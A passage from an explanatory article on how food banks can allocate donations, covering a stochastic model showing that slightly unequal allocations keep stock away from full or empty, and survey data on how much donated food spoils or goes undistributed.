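times as likely as the neighbouring level further from the middle. The store is full or empty a fraction

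$$\frac{2}{\,2\,\dfrac{\rho^{M/2}-1}{\rho-1}+\rho^{M/2}\,}$$

of the time. With $p=1/4$ and $d=0.05$, the probabilities are 0.275 and 0.225, so $\rho=1.22$. This seems a small change, but it compounds over every level between the edge and the middle. In a store of 100 units, $\rho^{50}$ is about 23,000, so the stock is about 23,000 times as likely to be at the middle as at either end. If one person comes in each round, the allocator creates this drift by giving 0.05 units less or more than the average, a gap of 0.1 between people.

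The table shows how rarely the store is full or empty.

| Capacity | Equal amounts | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units | 1 round in 11 | 1 in 33 | 1 in 142 |
| 40 units | 1 round in 21 | 1 in 272 | 1 in 8,311 |
| 100 units | 1 round in 51 | 1 in 114,000 | 1 in 1.6 billion |

The same happens in the full model. Onyeze and colleagues prove that if a gap of $\Delta$ is permitted, the inefficiency falls to order $e^{-\Delta M}$, up to a constant in the exponent. Their policy gives the average amount minus $\Delta/2$ when the store is less than half full, and the average plus $\Delta/2$ otherwise. At the food bank, where the average is 2 kg per visitor, a gap of 0.2 kg means giving 1.9 or 2.1 kg, which moves the stock towards half full by 250 kg a week.

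The policy does not forecast the next donation or the next crowd. It uses the long-run averages but can tolerate errors in them. If the sustainable amount were 1.95 kg, the stock would still rise when the policy gave out 1.9 kg and fall when it gave out 2.1 kg, whereas a fixed amount of 2 kg would slowly drain the store.

On a route with a fixed supply, doubling the permitted gap only halves the waste. In the store of 100 units, doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2 makes a full or empty store 14,000 times rarer. The results differ because a route ends while the allocator still holds a reserve for the last few stops, with no later visitors to give it to.

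No policy can improve on the exponential rate. Onyeze and colleagues prove this with a case in which one person arrives each round and the donation is equally likely to be 1 unit or nothing. An allocator who keeps all amounts within $\Delta$ of each other can vary the total handed out over $M/\Delta$ rounds by at most $M$. With $M=100$ and $\Delta=0.1$, that is 100 units over 1,000 rounds. With probability of order $e^{-\Delta M}$, total donations over that many rounds differ from their average by more than the store and this flexibility can absorb together. Even knowing every future donation wouldn't help, because the allocator can't change the amounts enough.

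The number of people never varies in this case, so Onyeze and colleagues conclude that uncertain supply, rather than uncertain demand, drives the trade-off. The proof shows that random donations are enough to cause the trade-off, but it doesn't rule out that random demand can cause it too. Suppose 1 unit arrives in every round, and either nobody or two people come, with equal probability. If each visitor gets about 1 unit, the stock rises or falls by 1, just as it does when donations are random.

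In simulations with stores of 10 to 100 units, allowing a slight gap cut inefficiency sharply when donations and crowds followed bell curves. The gains were smaller when very large donations were more common. The pattern also held when supply and demand followed a regular cycle, as long as the allocator used averages over the whole cycle.

Neither model covers food that spoils. A food bank that receives 5,000 kg a week and keeps 25,000 kg in stock holds its food for five weeks on average, which is fine for rice but much too long for lettuce. A larger stock makes it easier to keep allocations nearly equal, but it also keeps food in storage longer.

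### What food banks record

Banerjee and colleagues cite a 2020 report by the US Environmental Protection Agency for the share of donated food that spoils. The share was 3 percent for agencies in Feeding America, a national network of food banks, 2.4 percent for an organization in Boston and 6 percent for one in Rochester.

The data behind the national figure may be older. According to EPA's *Excess Food Opportunities Map Version 3.1* (2025), Feeding America supplied the agency with food banks' own reports of wasted food in 2015. The current map includes 8,460 food banks, pantries and soup kitchens but doesn't estimate their waste, because its new data source doesn't cover it.

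Banerjee and colleagues also report that around 20 percent of food banks distribute less than 90 percent of what they receive. This figure comes from an even older survey, which Ohls, Saleem-Ismail and colleagues ran for the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service. Between March and October 2000, 395 of the 402 food banks they had identified responded. Of these, 12.7 percent said they distributed less than 85 percent of their food, and another 7.8 percent said 85 to 89 percent. The average was 93.1 percent and the median 97 percent, so most food banks lost little and a minority lost a lot. The median food bank received about 2.4 million pounds a year, enough for roughly 2 million meals, so each percentage point of its food was about 20,000 meals.

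Ohls and colleagues offer two explanations for the losses. Some food banks may receive more than they can use, or food may spoil before they can distribute it. Other food may be old or spoiled when it arrives. Holding food back could cause only the first kind of loss. The survey didn't measure how much each cause contributed, but 78 percent of food banks said they received food they couldn't use. About half of those food banks spent more than two hours of paid staff time a week getting rid of it.

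A British figure is similar. According to the Big Issue, the charity FareShare passes on more than 96 percent of the food it receives.

These losses are far below the 32 percent in the ginger simulation, but perishable food makes up only part of what food banks handle. Banerjee and colleagues put its share at 35 percent for one North Carolina food bank, and the share of fresh produce alone at 29 percent for one in Los Angeles. If 3 percent of all food spoils and nearly all of that is perishable, then food banks lose about a tenth of their perishable food. Overall waste may also be low because they already give fresh food out quickly, so it may be a poor guide to how much would spoil if they held back more. To find out, a food bank could weigh what each truck brings back and record how much of it goes out again.
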